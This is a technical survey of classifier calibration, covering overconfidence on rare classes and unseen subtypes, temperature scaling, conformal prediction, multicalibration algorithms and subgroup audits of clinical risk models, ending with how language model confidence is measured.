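The average lift is inversely proportional to class size. The common class is 5.7 times as large as the rare one, so the average lift of a rare example is 5.7 times that of a common one. The lift doesn't carry over to new examples, because they don't share the peculiarities that produced it.

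The margins turn into overconfidence through the process that Guo and colleagues suggested for large networks. After a linear classifier has separated the training examples, further training raises its confidence by enlarging all its weights. In the extreme case, its confidence on new examples would also be close to 100%, so its overconfidence would equal its error rate. In the simulated setting, 19% of its rare-class predictions would be wrong, compared with 4% of its common-class predictions. The ECE would be only about 0.06 because the classifier predicts the common class 86% of the time.

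Lyu and colleagues found the same cut-off pattern of training scores in gene activity data from immune cells, photographs of dogs and deer, and film reviews. For the photographs and reviews, they took features from pretrained networks and trained only the last layer. Their theorems cover two classes and idealised features, and they offer only a conjecture for three or more classes. They do not resolve how imbalance affects the features when the whole network is trained.

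A common remedy moves the boundary back until both classes have the same error rate. This helps the classifier find rare examples, but it can make rare-class predictions more overconfident, because the score no longer reflects how rare the class is. Suppose $a = 1$, the boundary lies halfway between the classes, and a new example scores 1. The usual conversion gives a confidence of 0.73 that the example belongs to the rare class. By Bayes' rule, such a prediction is right 45% of the time if the class makes up 10% of cases, and only 13% of the time if it makes up 2%. In simulations with rebalanced classifiers, calibration error grew as the rare class became rarer. Lyu and colleagues proved the same trend for the Brier score.

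### Predictions of a rare class and examples of one

The 25% in the table is the share of new rare-class examples that the classifier misses. The 19% mentioned after it is the share of new examples the classifier assigns to the rare class that belong to the common one. Strictly speaking, only the 19% bears on calibration, because it starts from the prediction, which is known at the time, and measures how often the true class differs.

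*Top-label calibration and multiclass-to-binary reductions* (Gupta and Ramdas, 2021) turns this into a requirement called top-label calibration. For every class, among all predictions of that class with confidence $p$, a share $p$ must be correct. This is stricter than the condition that Perez-Lebel and colleagues call by the same name, which pools the predictions of all classes. Gupta and Ramdas argue that pooling makes confidence hard to use for decisions. A doctor who reads "melanoma, 0.8" wants to know how often melanoma predictions at that confidence are right, and the accuracy of harmless-mole predictions is little help. Gupta and Ramdas's method recalibrates the predictions of each class separately. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, it had lower calibration error than temperature scaling, both by predicted class and classwise. But it needs enough held-out predictions of each class, which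 are hard to collect for rare classes.

Which predictions are overconfident also depends on the mix of classes. If the simulated classifier were tested on equal numbers of both classes, its overall error rate would rise from 6% to 14%. Only 4% of its rare-class predictions would be wrong, compared with 21% of its common-class predictions, because many more of the examples it labeled common would be rare. Researchers often make this change in published experiments by training on long-tailed data and testing on balanced data. If they fit a temperature on held-out images with the long-tailed mix, the classifier will usually still be overconfident on the balanced test data.

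The share of rare examples that a classifier misses still matters and has its own measures. *Making Reliable and Flexible Decisions in Long-tailed Classification* (2025) uses the false head rate, the share of rare-class ("tail") examples that a classifier assigns to common ("head") classes. A more elaborate approach is conformal prediction, which replaces the single predicted class with a set of classes. Coverage is how often the set contains the true class, and an engineer uses held-out examples to choose a threshold that gives a coverage of at least, for example, 90%.

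The guarantee holds on average over all cases, so it has the same weakness as a low ECE. If common classes make up 95% of cases and have 92% coverage, average coverage is still 90% when rare classes have only 52%. *Conformal Prediction Meets Long-tail Classification* (2025) reports this kind of imbalance on long-tailed versions of CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. With each of the four scoring rules tested, the standard method covered common classes more often than the target and rare classes less often.

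A separate threshold for each class would solve the problem if every class had enough held-out examples. *Predicted Class Correction* (Octadion, Yudistira and Nakashima, 2026) reports that the median class has three held-out examples in Pl@ntNet-300K, a collection of plant photographs, and two in iNaturalist-2018. With no examples at all, the standard class-by-class method puts every class in the set, which is safe but useless. *Conformal Prediction for Long-Tailed Classification* (Ding et al., 2026) proposes a compromise between shared and separate thresholds that lets a user accept somewhat larger sets in exchange for better coverage of rare classes.

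Octadion and colleagues instead predict a class's threshold from the weights of the network's last layer. If a class has weights close to those of many other classes, the network easily confuses it with them, so it probably needs a looser threshold. In one example, the shared threshold included a class in the prediction set if the network gave it a probability of at least 3.4%. The method lowered this to 1.9% for a kind of audio equipment with no held-out examples, and the class's coverage rose from 66% to 75%. A threshold chosen with the test labels would have reached 80%. Across the ImageNet classes without held-out examples, the coverage of the worst class rose by 5.8 percentage points (confidence interval 0.6 to 11.0), while the average set size stayed the same.

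They also found that nobody can demonstrate an improvement in worst-class coverage with fewer than about 35 test examples per class, even with thresholds chosen using the test labels. This is because some classes will have low measured coverage by chance. If 1,000 classes each have a true coverage of 90% and three test examples, on average one of them will miss all three, and its measured coverage will be zero. Calibration checks by predicted class have the same problem.

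### Long-tailed image experiments

*Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* (2026) is one of the few recent papers to report a class-by-class measure of calibration. For networks trained on a long-tailed version of CIFAR-10, it reports both the ECE and the static calibration error, a classwise counterpart of the ECE that is averaged over the ten classes.

| Method | Accuracy | ECE | Static calibration error |
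|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 85.30% | 9.35% | 2.22% |
| Label smoothing | 86.58% | 5.00% | 1.47% |
| Standard training with temperature scaling | 85.30% | 3.42% | 1.84% |
| The paper's own method with temperature scaling | 89.70% | 3.09% | 1.04% |

Temperature scaling reduced the ECE by 63% but the static calibration error by only 17%. Label smoothing had a higher ECE than temperature scaling but a lower static calibration error, so choosing between them by ECE would give worse class probabilities. The two measures are on different scales because most of the probabilities behind the static calibration error are close to zero, so only changes within a column are informative. The static calibration error is also an average over classes, so a value of 1.84% could mean that all ten classes have that error, or that one has an error of 18.4% and the others have none.

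Imbalance also changes the confidence levels at which calibration errors occur. *Quantile-Adaptive Temperature Scaling for Confidence Calibration* (Chakraborty, Fillioux and colleagues, 2026) ranked predictions by confidence and compared confidence with accuracy along the ranking. With balanced training data, the largest gaps were among the least confident predictions. With long-tailed data, they moved to the middle of the ranking, which the paper attributes to medium-frequency classes that produce many moderately confident errors. Its method sets each prediction's temperature according to its rank. This is more flexible than using a single temperature, but rare-class and common-class predictions with the same confidence still get the same temperature.

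Changes to training can have larger effects, though the evidence is mixed. *Too Sure to Be Safe* (2026) studied models that detect rare anomalies in computer logs. Training on more anomalies or fewer normal entries improved calibration only slightly. A loss function that penalises errors on the rare class more heavily reduced average confidence on wrong predictions from 0.996 to 0.718. Average confidence on errors is a poor measure of calibration, but the ECE and Brier score also fell, which is better evidence.

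In *Reliability-Aware Ensemble Classification Under Class Imbalance* (2026), networks that classified cells from cervical smears were underconfident. They had been trained with weighted sampling, which shows a network rare classes more often than they occur. Temperatures below 1 raise confidence, and the fitted temperatures averaged 0.40 for a convolutional network and were about 0.25 for two transformers. The search allowed nothing below 0.25, so the best value for the transformers may have been lower. The paper describes the underconfidence as consistent with weighted sampling. But accuracy was above 99% in most configurations, so average confidence could exceed it by less than one percentage point in those cases, whatever the sampling. An engineer therefore can't infer from imbalance alone whether confidence needs to go down or up.

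### Known categories with missing subtypes

Thousands of training images for a class can still leave out most of the variety within it. A classifier that has learned "bear" from brown bears and polar bears may receive a photograph of a sun bear. The correct label is still "bear", but the subtype is new to the classifier. *Subtype Robustness Is Not Just Accuracy* (Su, Julbe i Juanola and Hu, 2026) tests how well classifiers stay calibrated on such images.

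Their largest benchmark, ImageNet-25, has 25 broad categories. The researchers trained networks to predict the category from images of 383 subtypes, then tested them on new images of those subtypes and on images of 3,872 unseen ones. Living17 and Nonliving26 have two seen and two unseen subtypes in each category. In iNaturalist-25, the categories are biological orders, and the researchers split the species in each order into seen and unseen ones. The table shows the results for ResNet-50, with each cell giving the value on seen subtypes followed by the value on unseen ones.

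| Benchmark | Accuracy | Confidence | ECE (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-25 | 91.0% → 60.7% | 93.4% → 82.3% | 2.5 → 21.7 |
| Living17 | 89.2% → 56.8% | 93.4% → 84.4% | 4.5 → 27.6 |
| Nonliving26 | 84.0% → 45.3% | 88.1% → 71.8% | 4.4 → 26.5 |
| iNaturalist-25 | 76.2% → 63.6% | 86.6% → 82.9% | 10.3 → 19.3 |

On the unseen subtypes in ImageNet-25, accuracy fell by 30 points and confidence by 11. The ECE on these subtypes was almost exactly the difference between confidence and accuracy, so nearly all of the calibration error was overconfidence. The pattern was the same for every architecture tested and on CIFAR-100. Across all 22 combinations of network and dataset, the ECE was between 5 and 28 points higher on unseen subtypes.

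Differences in image or label quality seem unlikely to fully explain the gaps between seen and unseen subtypes. Such differences are possible in ImageNet-25, where the seen subtypes come from the standard 1,000 ImageNet classes and the unseen ones from a larger version of the collection. But in Living17 and Nonliving26, both groups come from the standard classes, and the gaps were slightly larger.

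Su and colleagues also asked whether a network's confidence falls less for new subtypes than for corrupted images. A corruption that causes more errors should also lower confidence more, so they compared the two at equal accuracy loss. They applied 15 kinds of corruption, at five severities each, to the test images of seen subtypes, and interpolated between severities to estimate how much each corruption would lower confidence when it lowered accuracy as much as the new subtypes did. For example, if blur lowers accuracy by 20 points and confidence by 12 at one severity, and by 40 and 24 at the next, the estimated confidence loss at an accuracy loss of 30 points is 18. They excluded corruptions whose five severities did not span the required accuracy loss and averaged the estimates for the rest.

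When corruption and unseen subtypes reduced accuracy by the same amount, corruption lowered confidence by 17.3 points on average and unseen subtypes lowered it by 9.9. Corruption lowered confidence more on all four benchmarks. On ImageNet-25, confidence fell by 18.6 points under corruption and 10.8 with unseen subtypes. Both drops were smaller than the drop in accuracy, so both shifts made the network more overconfident, but unseen subtypes did so considerably more. The comparison is weakest on iNaturalist-25, where only three corruptions qualified because most of the others lowered accuracy too much even at the lowest severity. The researchers ran this test only with ResNet-50.

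The difference may arise because blur and noise weaken the features the network uses, so all the scores become less distinct. A clear photograph of an unfamiliar animal can still contain strong features of a known category, and the network may have no features that would mark the animal as unfamiliar.

### Recalibration and novelty detectors

Su and colleagues fitted a temperature on held-out images of seen subtypes. On ImageNet-25 this reduced the ECE on seen subtypes from 2.5 to 1.4 points, but the ECE on unseen subtypes fell only from 21.7 to 17.8. The best result was on iNaturalist-25, where the ECE on unseen species fell from 19.3 to 8.3, still six times the ECE on seen species after temperature scaling. Vector scaling, which fits separate numbers for each category, did slightly better than temperature scaling on ImageNet-25 and worse on the other three benchmarks.

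The researchers then fitted a temperature on the unseen subtypes, using the test labels, to see whether any single temperature could work. The fitted values were between about 2 and 3, compared with 1.2 to 1.7 for the seen subtypes, and reduced the ECE on unseen subtypes to between 2 and 5 points. The same temperatures made the networks underconfident on seen subtypes, where the ECE rose to about 10 points. A system would therefore need to identify which images show new subtypes before choosing the right temperature.

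Novelty detectors, also called out-of-distribution detectors, are supposed to provide that information. Su and colleagues tried three standard ones:

- The maximum softmax probability is the network's confidence, and a low value counts as a sign of novelty.
- The energy score combines the raw scores of all categories and signals novelty when none of them is high.
- The Mahalanobis distance measures how far an image's features lie from the nearest category average in the training data, relative to the usual spread.

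Each detector's score is its AUROC, here the probability that it ranks a random image of an unseen subtype as more novel than a random image of a seen one. A perfect detector scores 1 and guessing scores 0.5. On ImageNet-25, confidence scored 0.72, energy 0.71 and Mahalanobis distance 0.45. On iNaturalist-25, confidence and energy both scored 0.56.

An AUROC of 0.72 is of little practical use here. At a cut-off that flags 5% of images of seen subtypes, confidence flagged 12% to 16% of images of unseen ones on the three ImageNet benchmarks. If 100 of 1,000 images show new subtypes, the detector would flag about 45 familiar images and 12 to 16 new ones, and miss the other 84 to 88. The Mahalanobis distance probably fails because the networks learned only broad categories. Separating breeds in its features does not help a network label them all "dog", so the features of a new breed are close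 to those of familiar breeds.

Confidence was also less useful for finding errors on unseen subtypes. In ImageNet-25, a random correct prediction had higher confidence than a random wrong one 93% of the time on seen subtypes, but only 78% of the time on unseen ones. An operator who sends the least confident predictions for human review would therefore catch a smaller share of the mistakes. Temperature scaling can't do much about this, because it leaves the order of the predictions almost unchanged.

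### Variety in training and the effect of pretraining

The number of subtypes in the training data for each ImageNet-25 category ranged from one for fungi to 117 for dogs. Overconfidence on unseen subtypes tended to be higher in categories with fewer seen subtypes, with a rank correlation of −0.82.

| Category | Seen subtypes | Accuracy, seen → unseen | ECE, seen → unseen (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
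| Fungus | 1 | 70.9% → 17.3% | 17.2 → 56.3 |
| Big cat | 3 | 96.0% → 5.3% | 2.1 → 80.6 |
| Footwear | 4 | 86.7% → 59.7% | 6.1 → 20.6 |
| Vegetable | 11 | 93.3% → 49.7% | 2.9 → 27.5 |
| Dog | 117 | 98.7% → 96.0% | 1.4 → 2.2 |

These figures are for images grouped by true category, which is part of the outcome, so they don't measure calibration in the strict sense. The ImageNet-25 total avoids this problem, because it contains all the categories in equal numbers and knowing that a subtype is new does not reveal its category. Grouping by true category is unlikely to explain the contrast within the table, since seen big cats were grouped the same way and had an ECE of only 2.1 points. The benchmark has a separate "cat" category, and confusion between the two may account for some of the collapse on unseen big cats.

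Dogs also had far more training images than fungi, so the correlation does not show that variety matters. Su and colleagues therefore trained networks with one, two, three or four subtypes per category, keeping the number of images per category fixed. The gap in ECE between seen and unseen subtypes shrank from 30.6 points with one subtype to 22.6 with four. Accuracy on unseen subtypes rose from 26% to 46%, and the reported ECE implies that average confidence on them also rose, from about 59% to 72%. Variety thus reduced overconfidence because it raised accuracy more than confidence.

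Su and colleagues cite the inflated training scores described by Lyu and colleagues as a possible mechanism, treating unseen subtypes as the extreme case of rarity. The analogy is loose because the theory concerns a labelled class with few training examples, whereas an unseen subtype has no training examples whose scores could be inflated, and the category it belongs to may be common. A simpler account is that a network trained on three kinds of big cat learns features that identify those three, and nothing in its training penalises high confidence on a fourth.

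All the networks in the main comparison started from random weights. A separate test on ImageNet-25 used a ResNet-50 pretrained on the 1,000 standard ImageNet classes, with its features kept fixed and only a new last layer trained. The gap in ECE between seen and unseen subtypes fell from 19.2 to 12.8 points. From seen to unseen subtypes, accuracy dropped by 28.0 points, almost as much as the 30.3 without pretraining, but confidence dropped by 14.5 points instead of 11.2. The AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance rose from 0.45 to 0.75, as one would expect if the pretrained features kept subtypes apart.

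Pretraining also removed most of the difference between how confidence responded to unseen subtypes and to corrupted images. For each point of accuracy lost on unseen subtypes, confidence fell by 0.52 points in the pretrained network and 0.37 in the network trained from scratch. For each point lost on corrupted images, it fell by 0.56 and 0.76 points, respectively. The finding that confidence responds much less to new subtypes than to corruption may therefore apply mainly to networks trained from scratch.

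Large foundation models might do even better. In the study by Roschewitz and colleagues, which included Living17, fine-tuned foundation models were better calibrated under shift. But the broad image collections used for pretraining probably contain many of the subtypes that Living17 holds out, so these subtypes may not have been new to the models. Su and colleagues avoided this overlap in their pretraining test by taking the unseen subtypes from outside the 1,000 standard classes. However, they used only image data and did not test foundation models or models that combine images and text.

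## Subgroup audits of tabular, image and text models

Su and colleagues could measure overconfidence on unseen subtypes only because they had held those subtypes out of training. Many other groups are easier to check. Hospital records, for example, give each patient's age and sex, so anyone with access can compare predicted and observed risk in each group. But groups overlap, so correcting predictions for one can worsen calibration in another, and some groups are too small for a reliable comparison.

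### A definition for overlapping groups

Multicalibration began as a standard of fairness. In *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*, Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017) describe a bank that predicts whether applicants will repay a mortgage. If people in a disadvantaged community repay less often on average, the bank could give all of them the same low probability. Its predictions would be calibrated for the community as a whole, but members who are likely to repay would be refused. To prevent this, multicalibration also requires the predictions to be calibrated for smaller groups that the bank could identify from its data.

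Let $f(X)$ be the predicted probability for a person with data $X$, let $Y$ be the outcome (1 or 0), and let $\mathcal{C}$ be a chosen collection of groups. The model is multicalibrated on $\mathcal{C}$ if

$$\mathbb{E}[\,Y - f(X) \mid X \in S,\ f(X) = v\,] \approx 0 \quad \text{for every group } S \text{ in } \mathcal{C} \text{ and every predicted value } v.$$

Hébert-Johnson and colleagues allow an average gap up to a tolerance $\alpha$, and exempt a share $\alpha$ of each group because some predicted values occur too rarely to check. In practice, they also sort predictions into bins. A cell consists of the members of one group whose predictions fall in one bin.

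A weaker condition, multiaccuracy, requires only that the average prediction match the average outcome in each group. Suppose everyone in a group has a 50% risk, but a model gives half of them a probability of 0 and the other half 1. The average prediction is correct, but each individual prediction is off by 0.5. Multicalibration rules this out because it applies the same requirement separately to each predicted value within the group.

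### Repairing a model one cell at a time

Hébert-Johnson and colleagues also gave an algorithm that produces a multicalibrated model:

1. Start with an existing model's predictions, or with 0.5 for everyone.
2. For each sufficiently large cell, compare the average prediction with the share of positive outcomes.
3. If the two differ by more than the tolerance, add the difference to every prediction in the cell, keeping the results between 0 and 1.
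4. Repeat until no cell needs a correction.

Suppose a model predicts a 30% risk for each of 400 patients, and the collection contains two overlapping groups, women and people over 65. There are 100 older women, 100 younger women, 100 older men and 100 younger men, with true risks of 50%, 30%, 30% and 10%. The average risk is 30%, so the model is calibrated overall. The table shows the steps of the repair, which treats each distinct prediction as its own bin. The last column is the average squared difference between the prediction and the true risk.

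| Correction | Older women | Younger women | Older men | Younger men | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.0200 |
| Women at 0.30 move to 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.0150 |
| Over-65s at 0.40 move to 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.0125 |
| Women at 0.40 move to 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.0100 |

The first correction is right for women on average, but it makes the predictions for younger women worse. This becomes visible only after the second correction separates older women from younger women. The algorithm then stops because both groups are calibrated at every predicted value. Younger men belong to neither group, so their predicted risk is still three times their true risk. If the collection also included "all patients", four more corrections would bring every prediction to its true value.

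The algorithm always stops, because each correction reduces the squared error by the square of the gap times the cell's share of the population. The first correction in the table, for example, reduces it by 0.1² × 0.5 = 0.005. The squared error cannot fall below zero, so the algorithm can make only a limited number of corrections above the tolerance. The corrections also make the predictions more accurate, as long as the measured outcome rates are close to the true ones.

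With a finite sample, this condition can fail. Each correction changes which people share a cell, so the same data determine both the correction and which cells the algorithm checks next, and the algorithm can fit chance patterns. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues limit this overfitting by adding noise and by revealing a cell's measured outcome rate only if the current prediction is far from it. They also show that for rich collections of groups, finding a miscalibrated group is in general as hard as a learning problem that computer scientists consider intractable.

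### How often a repair helps

The largest test of whether ordinary models need such a repair is by Hansen, Devic and colleagues (2024), in *When is Multicalibration Post-Processing Necessary?* They used nine datasets, each with a yes-or-no outcome:

- five tables of personal data, covering income, bank marketing, credit default, mortgage applications and medical visits
- two collections of text, online comments and product reviews
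- two collections of images, faces and tissue slides

For each dataset they defined 10 to 20 overlapping groups, such as "Black women" or "married, age over 60", and left out groups below 0.5% of the data. They compared uncorrected models, models with ordinary recalibration, and models repaired by either of two multicalibration methods, the algorithm of Hébert-Johnson and colleagues or a newer family of methods based on game theory. On the tabular data alone they ran the repairs more than 40,000 times on over 1,000 trained models.

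The next table shows their results for the medical-visits dataset, measured with a smoothed version of the ECE that needs no bins. All values except those in the first column of numbers are for the worst group.

| Model | Whole test set, uncorrected | Worst group, uncorrected | Original repair | Game-based repair | Isotonic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 0.024 | 0.086 | 0.104 | 0.076 | 0.089 |
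| Random forest | 0.021 | 0.083 | 0.104 | 0.101 | 0.084 |
| Logistic regression | 0.022 | 0.083 | 0.104 | 0.090 | 0.097 |
| Decision tree | 0.047 | 0.166 | 0.104 | 0.155 | 0.186 |
| Support vector machine | 0.072 | 0.186 | 0.104 | 0.155 | 0.218 |
| Naive Bayes | 0.164 | 0.287 | 0.104 | 0.155 | 0.122 |

The first three models were well calibrated overall, and neither repair improved their worst group by a statistically significant amount. The worst group did improve in the other three, which were poorly calibrated overall. Hansen and colleagues conclude that on tabular data, models that are calibrated without correction also tend to be multicalibrated. This is true only in a relative sense, since the worst-group error of the first three models was still about four times their overall error. Some of that difference must be noise, because the dataset has only about 11,000 people.

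The original repair gives all six models the same worst-group error and the same accuracy, 83.5%, probably because the best setting used all the training data for the repair and left none for the model. The repair would then have started from a constant prediction and replaced the model. For the support vector machine, the repair reduced the worst-group error but lowered accuracy by two percentage points.

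Mortgage applications were an exception, as the repair lowered the worst-group error by 0.03 to 0.07 even for neural networks, random forests and logistic regression. This does not fit well with the paper's summary that neural networks on tabular data do not benefit. The neural network had the best worst-group calibration when 40% of the training data was set aside for the repair, but the best accuracy when 10% was set aside.

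Larger models of images and text had more to gain. The original repair lowered the worst-group error in five of six experiments:

- from 0.07 to 0.02 for a Vision Transformer on tissue slides
- from 0.094 to 0.047 for a ResNet on product reviews, with accuracy falling from 86.7% to 84.8%
- from 0.060 to 0.043 for DistilBERT, a small language model, on online comments

Isotonic regression did even better on the comments, with a worst-group error of 0.032. This ordinary recalibration method fits a rising step function that maps old probabilities to new ones. Like temperature scaling, it ignores groups, so its success suggests that much of that model's miscalibration was common to all groups. Hansen and colleagues recommend trying such methods first, because the multicalibration algorithms needed long searches for good settings and many settings brought no improvement.

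### When ordinary training is enough

A theorem in *Loss Minimization Yields Multicalibration for Large Neural Networks* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2023) may explain the good results without repair. Suppose a network with $n$ nodes is miscalibrated on a group that a small network with $k$ nodes can recognise. Attaching the small network to the large one and using it to shift the predictions for that group, as the repair algorithm does, would produce a network with about $n + k$ nodes and a lower squared loss.

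If a network has the lowest possible loss for its size but is still badly miscalibrated, a few more nodes would therefore reduce the lowest possible loss substantially. This minimum loss starts at 1 or less and never rises with size, so it can drop substantially at only a limited number of sizes. By the theorem, for any $\alpha$ above zero, at all but at most $(k+2)/\alpha$ sizes, every network whose loss is within $\varepsilon$ of the minimum has a multicalibration error of at most $\sqrt{\alpha + \varepsilon}$.

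For groups that a 100-node network can recognise and an error limit of 0.1, $\alpha$ is 0.01 and at most 10,200 network sizes are exceptional, about 1% of all sizes up to a million nodes. But the theorem, like the ECE, weights a group's error by its share of the population, so an error of 0.40 in 1% of the population counts as 0.004. To rule out such an error, $\alpha$ must be 0.000016, which allows about 6.4 million exceptional sizes. The theorem therefore guarantees little about small groups unless the network is extremely large.

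The theorem also concerns the loss over the whole population, whereas engineers minimise the loss on a training set. The overconfident networks that Guo and colleagues tested show the difference, since temperature scaling improved their fit to held-out data. Błasiok and colleagues do not say how much data a network needs or whether the usual training methods reach the minimum, and they warn against reading the theorem as fairness "for free". The theorem also assumes that the network is used on the same distribution for which its loss is minimal, so a classifier could satisfy every condition on brown bears and polar bears without any guarantee for sun bears.

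### Boosted trees at industrial scale

Engineers at Meta found that their colleagues struggled to say which groups needed protection. *MCGrad* (Tax, Haimovich and colleagues, 2025) describes a repair that requires only a list of features, such as age and country. It uses gradient-boosted trees, which are sums of many small decision trees, each fitted to the errors left by the earlier ones. The trees receive the listed features and the model's current prediction, so they can find combinations such as "under 30, in Brazil, predicted risk above 0.6" where the prediction is off. Each round's corrected predictions become an input to the next. The process stops when the loss on held-out data no longer improves, so it may make no corrections at all.

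Tax and colleagues tested MCGrad on 11 public datasets, using it to correct the predictions of logistic regression. They measured multicalibration error with a metric from *Measuring multi-calibration* (Guy, Haimovich and colleagues, 2025). For each group, the metric takes the largest accumulated gap between outcomes and predictions over any range of predicted values and divides it by the variation expected from chance. The final score is the highest value across groups.

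| Method | Average reduction, combinations of all features | Average reduction, listed groups |
|---|---|---|
| MCGrad | 56.1% | 54% |
| An earlier tree-based repair | 11.9% | 51% |
| Isotonic regression | 9.6% | 16% |
| Original repair algorithm | 1.4% | 36% |

The first column of results favours MCGrad because the earlier tree-based method and the original algorithm received only the listed groups, fewer than 15 per dataset. On those groups, MCGrad did only slightly better than the earlier tree-based method.

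Tax and colleagues say their results contradict Hansen and colleagues' finding that isotonic regression is often competitive, but the two studies measured different things. Hansen and colleagues measured the size of the calibration error in the worst group, while Tax and colleagues measured the strength of the statistical evidence for an error, which grows with the amount of data. Their largest datasets had 3.2 million rows, compared with about 200,000 in the earlier study. MCGrad reduced the error score by 93% on one of these large datasets, but by only 2.8% on the medical-visits data, where Hansen and colleagues had also found little to gain.

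Meta has used MCGrad on hundreds of models. In live comparisons on 27 models that already had a simple recalibration, MCGrad did significantly better on 24. In a separate evaluation of 120 models, it improved the ECE of 86%. These are aggregate measures, so they don't show directly that calibration within groups improved. In the cases with the worst results, Tax and colleagues often found mistakes in how engineers had set up the data, such as training and test sets from clearly different populations. They warn that MCGrad can make predictions worse if the data change after recalibration.

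*Augmented Feature Boosting for Multicalibration* (Globus-Harris and Livni Navon, 2026) proves an error bound for every group in the collection, whereas earlier proofs for this approach bounded the average error over groups. The new bound holds if the trees can express a correction limited to one group and one range of predictions. The predictions need rounding into bins only once, at the end. However, trees that can express such corrections also need more examples to avoid overfitting.

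### Calibration by patient group

*Performance of the American Heart Association's PREVENT Equations* (2025) audited formulas that estimate a person's risk of cardiovascular disease. It reports calibration slopes by racial and ethnic group. A slope of 1 means that observed risk rises in step with predicted risk, and a lower slope indicates overestimated risk. The slope was 1.02 for Hispanic patients, 1.18 for White patients and 0.84 for Asian patients (95% confidence interval 0.78 to 0.90).

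Within the Asian group, the slope was 0.99 (0.90 to 1.08) for Asian Indian patients but 0.73 (0.67 to 0.80) for Chinese patients. A clinic that scaled down every Asian patient's predicted risk by the pooled Asian slope would still overestimate risk for Chinese patients and would begin to underestimate it for Asian Indian patients.

Whether a model can be calibrated for a group also depends on its inputs. *Effect of race and ethnicity on advanced breast cancer risk prediction* compared a model with and without race and ethnicity as inputs. Among women screened every year, the model with these inputs predicted numbers of advanced cancers that matched the observed numbers for both Asian and Black women. The model without them could not directly adjust for the difference between the groups, and it predicted 28% too many cases among Asian women and 39% too few among Black women.

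Some audits find little subgroup miscalibration. *Three-year cardiovascular risk prediction among people who use cocaine or methamphetamine* reports an observed-to-expected ratio of 1.00 for Black, White, female and male patients. These ratios establish only multiaccuracy, meaning that the average prediction is correct in each group. The average calibration error across predicted risks was slightly higher for Black patients, at 0.015, than for the other groups, at 0.008 to 0.012.

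### Groups too small to measure

*Same Hospital, Different Outcome* compared predicted and observed deaths among stroke patients in northern Israel. The model predicted 25.4 deaths among Jewish patients, where 31 occurred, and 15.6 among Arab patients, where 10 occurred. Predicted and observed deaths both total 41, as expected, because the researchers fitted the model to these patients. The ratios of observed to expected deaths were 1.22 (0.86 to 1.73) for Jewish patients and 0.64 (0.35 to 1.19) for Arab patients. Both intervals include 1, so this small sample does not give clear evidence of miscalibration in either group alone, although a test of the difference between the groups was just significant (*p* = 0.048). With four times as many patients and the same ratios, the interval for Arab patients would be roughly 0.47 to 0.87, which would be clear evidence that the model overestimated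 their deaths.

Checking many groups produces more false alarms. *Early radiology reports and ECG machine measurements*, a study of deaths in intensive care, flagged calibration gaps of 0.024 among 895 Black patients and 0.030, in the opposite direction, among 1,826 patients of other or unknown race. If 17% of patients died, the highest rate in any age group, the standard errors would be about 0.013 and 0.009. The first gap is just under two standard errors, which is weak evidence because the study checked many groups without adjusting for it. The second is more than three standard errors and harder to dismiss as chance.

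Auditors set a minimum group size. *Intersectional and Marginal Debiasing in Prediction Models for Emergency Admissions* used a tolerance of 0.01 and ignored groups below 0.1% of the sample. Measuring a risk of 10% to within 0.01 takes about 3,500 people. A group at the 0.1% cut-off would be that large only in a dataset of about 3.5 million, and dividing the group into bins would require even more data.

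The measure also determines how much small groups count. Suppose the true risk is about 20% in two groups, and predictions are off by 0.10 in the group of 100 people and by 0.01 in the group of 100,000.

- If the auditor compares the gaps themselves, the small group is ten times worse.
- If the auditor weights each gap by group size, the large group is a hundred times worse. *Unified Approach for Weakly Supervised Multicalibration* (2026) therefore reports a second measure that divides by group size, because small cells can otherwise look harmless when their error is large.
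- If the auditor divides each gap by its standard error, as Guy and colleagues do in a more refined form, the large group scores about 8 and the small one 2.5.

The last measure avoids most false alarms, but a small group may score low only because it has too few people for the measure to detect an error.

Building a multicalibrated model also takes more data than building a calibrated one. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026) proves that reducing the worst group's size-weighted ECE to $\varepsilon$ can require about $1/\varepsilon^3$ examples, compared with $1/\varepsilon^2$ for overall calibration. Halving the error can therefore take about eight times as much data, rather than four times. For a fixed, short list of groups, about $1/\varepsilon^2$ examples are enough, because an engineer can split the population into every combination of group memberships and estimate the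 rate in each one separately. But ten groups can produce 1,024 combinations, many with almost no examples in them.

### Groups that nobody listed

A multicalibrated model can make any prediction for people outside the listed groups, as Derhake, Devic and colleagues (2026) note in *Auditability and the Landscape of Distance to Multicalibration*. The younger men in the example above belonged to none of the listed groups. Listing every possible group would not solve this, because some groups, such as all the people for whom the model was wrong, can be identified only from the outcomes.

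Derhake and colleagues also show that, in general, no finite sample is enough for an auditor to measure how far a model's predictions would have to move to become perfectly multicalibrated. In their example, the distance is zero if one person's true risk has one exact value and at least 0.3 if the risk differs from that value even slightly. They propose a smoothed version of the distance that an auditor can estimate, but only for groups already on the list.

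MCGrad covers more of the unlisted groups because it searches combinations of features, and other methods look for groups that have no names. But a decision tree can separate Chinese from Asian Indian patients only if the records list the two groups separately or another recorded feature differs between them.

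## Language models across topics, difficulty and languages

Most questions to a language model have no recorded features, such as age or nationality, for a decision tree to sort them by. An auditor can instead group the questions by topic, difficulty or language, or search the text for unnamed groups. But the auditor must first decide how to define the model's confidence, because a language model writes text instead of choosing from a fixed list of classes.

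### Three ways to read a confidence

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for every possible next token. On a multiple-choice question, a researcher can take the probabilities of the answer letters, rescale them to add up to one, and use the largest as the confidence. Open answers are harder to score because they run over several tokens. If the tokens of an answer have probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.99, their product, 0.45, is the probability of the whole answer. Some studies use the geometric mean instead, which is 0.76 here, so that answers don't score lower just for being long. Neither number is strictly the probability that the answer is correct, because the model divides probability between wordings that may both be right, such as "Paris" and "the city of Paris".

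The second way to measure a model's confidence is to ask it for a percentage. This also works with commercial models whose token probabilities are hidden, but the numbers are coarse. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) found that 91% of the percentages ordinary chat models gave on one test were multiples of five.

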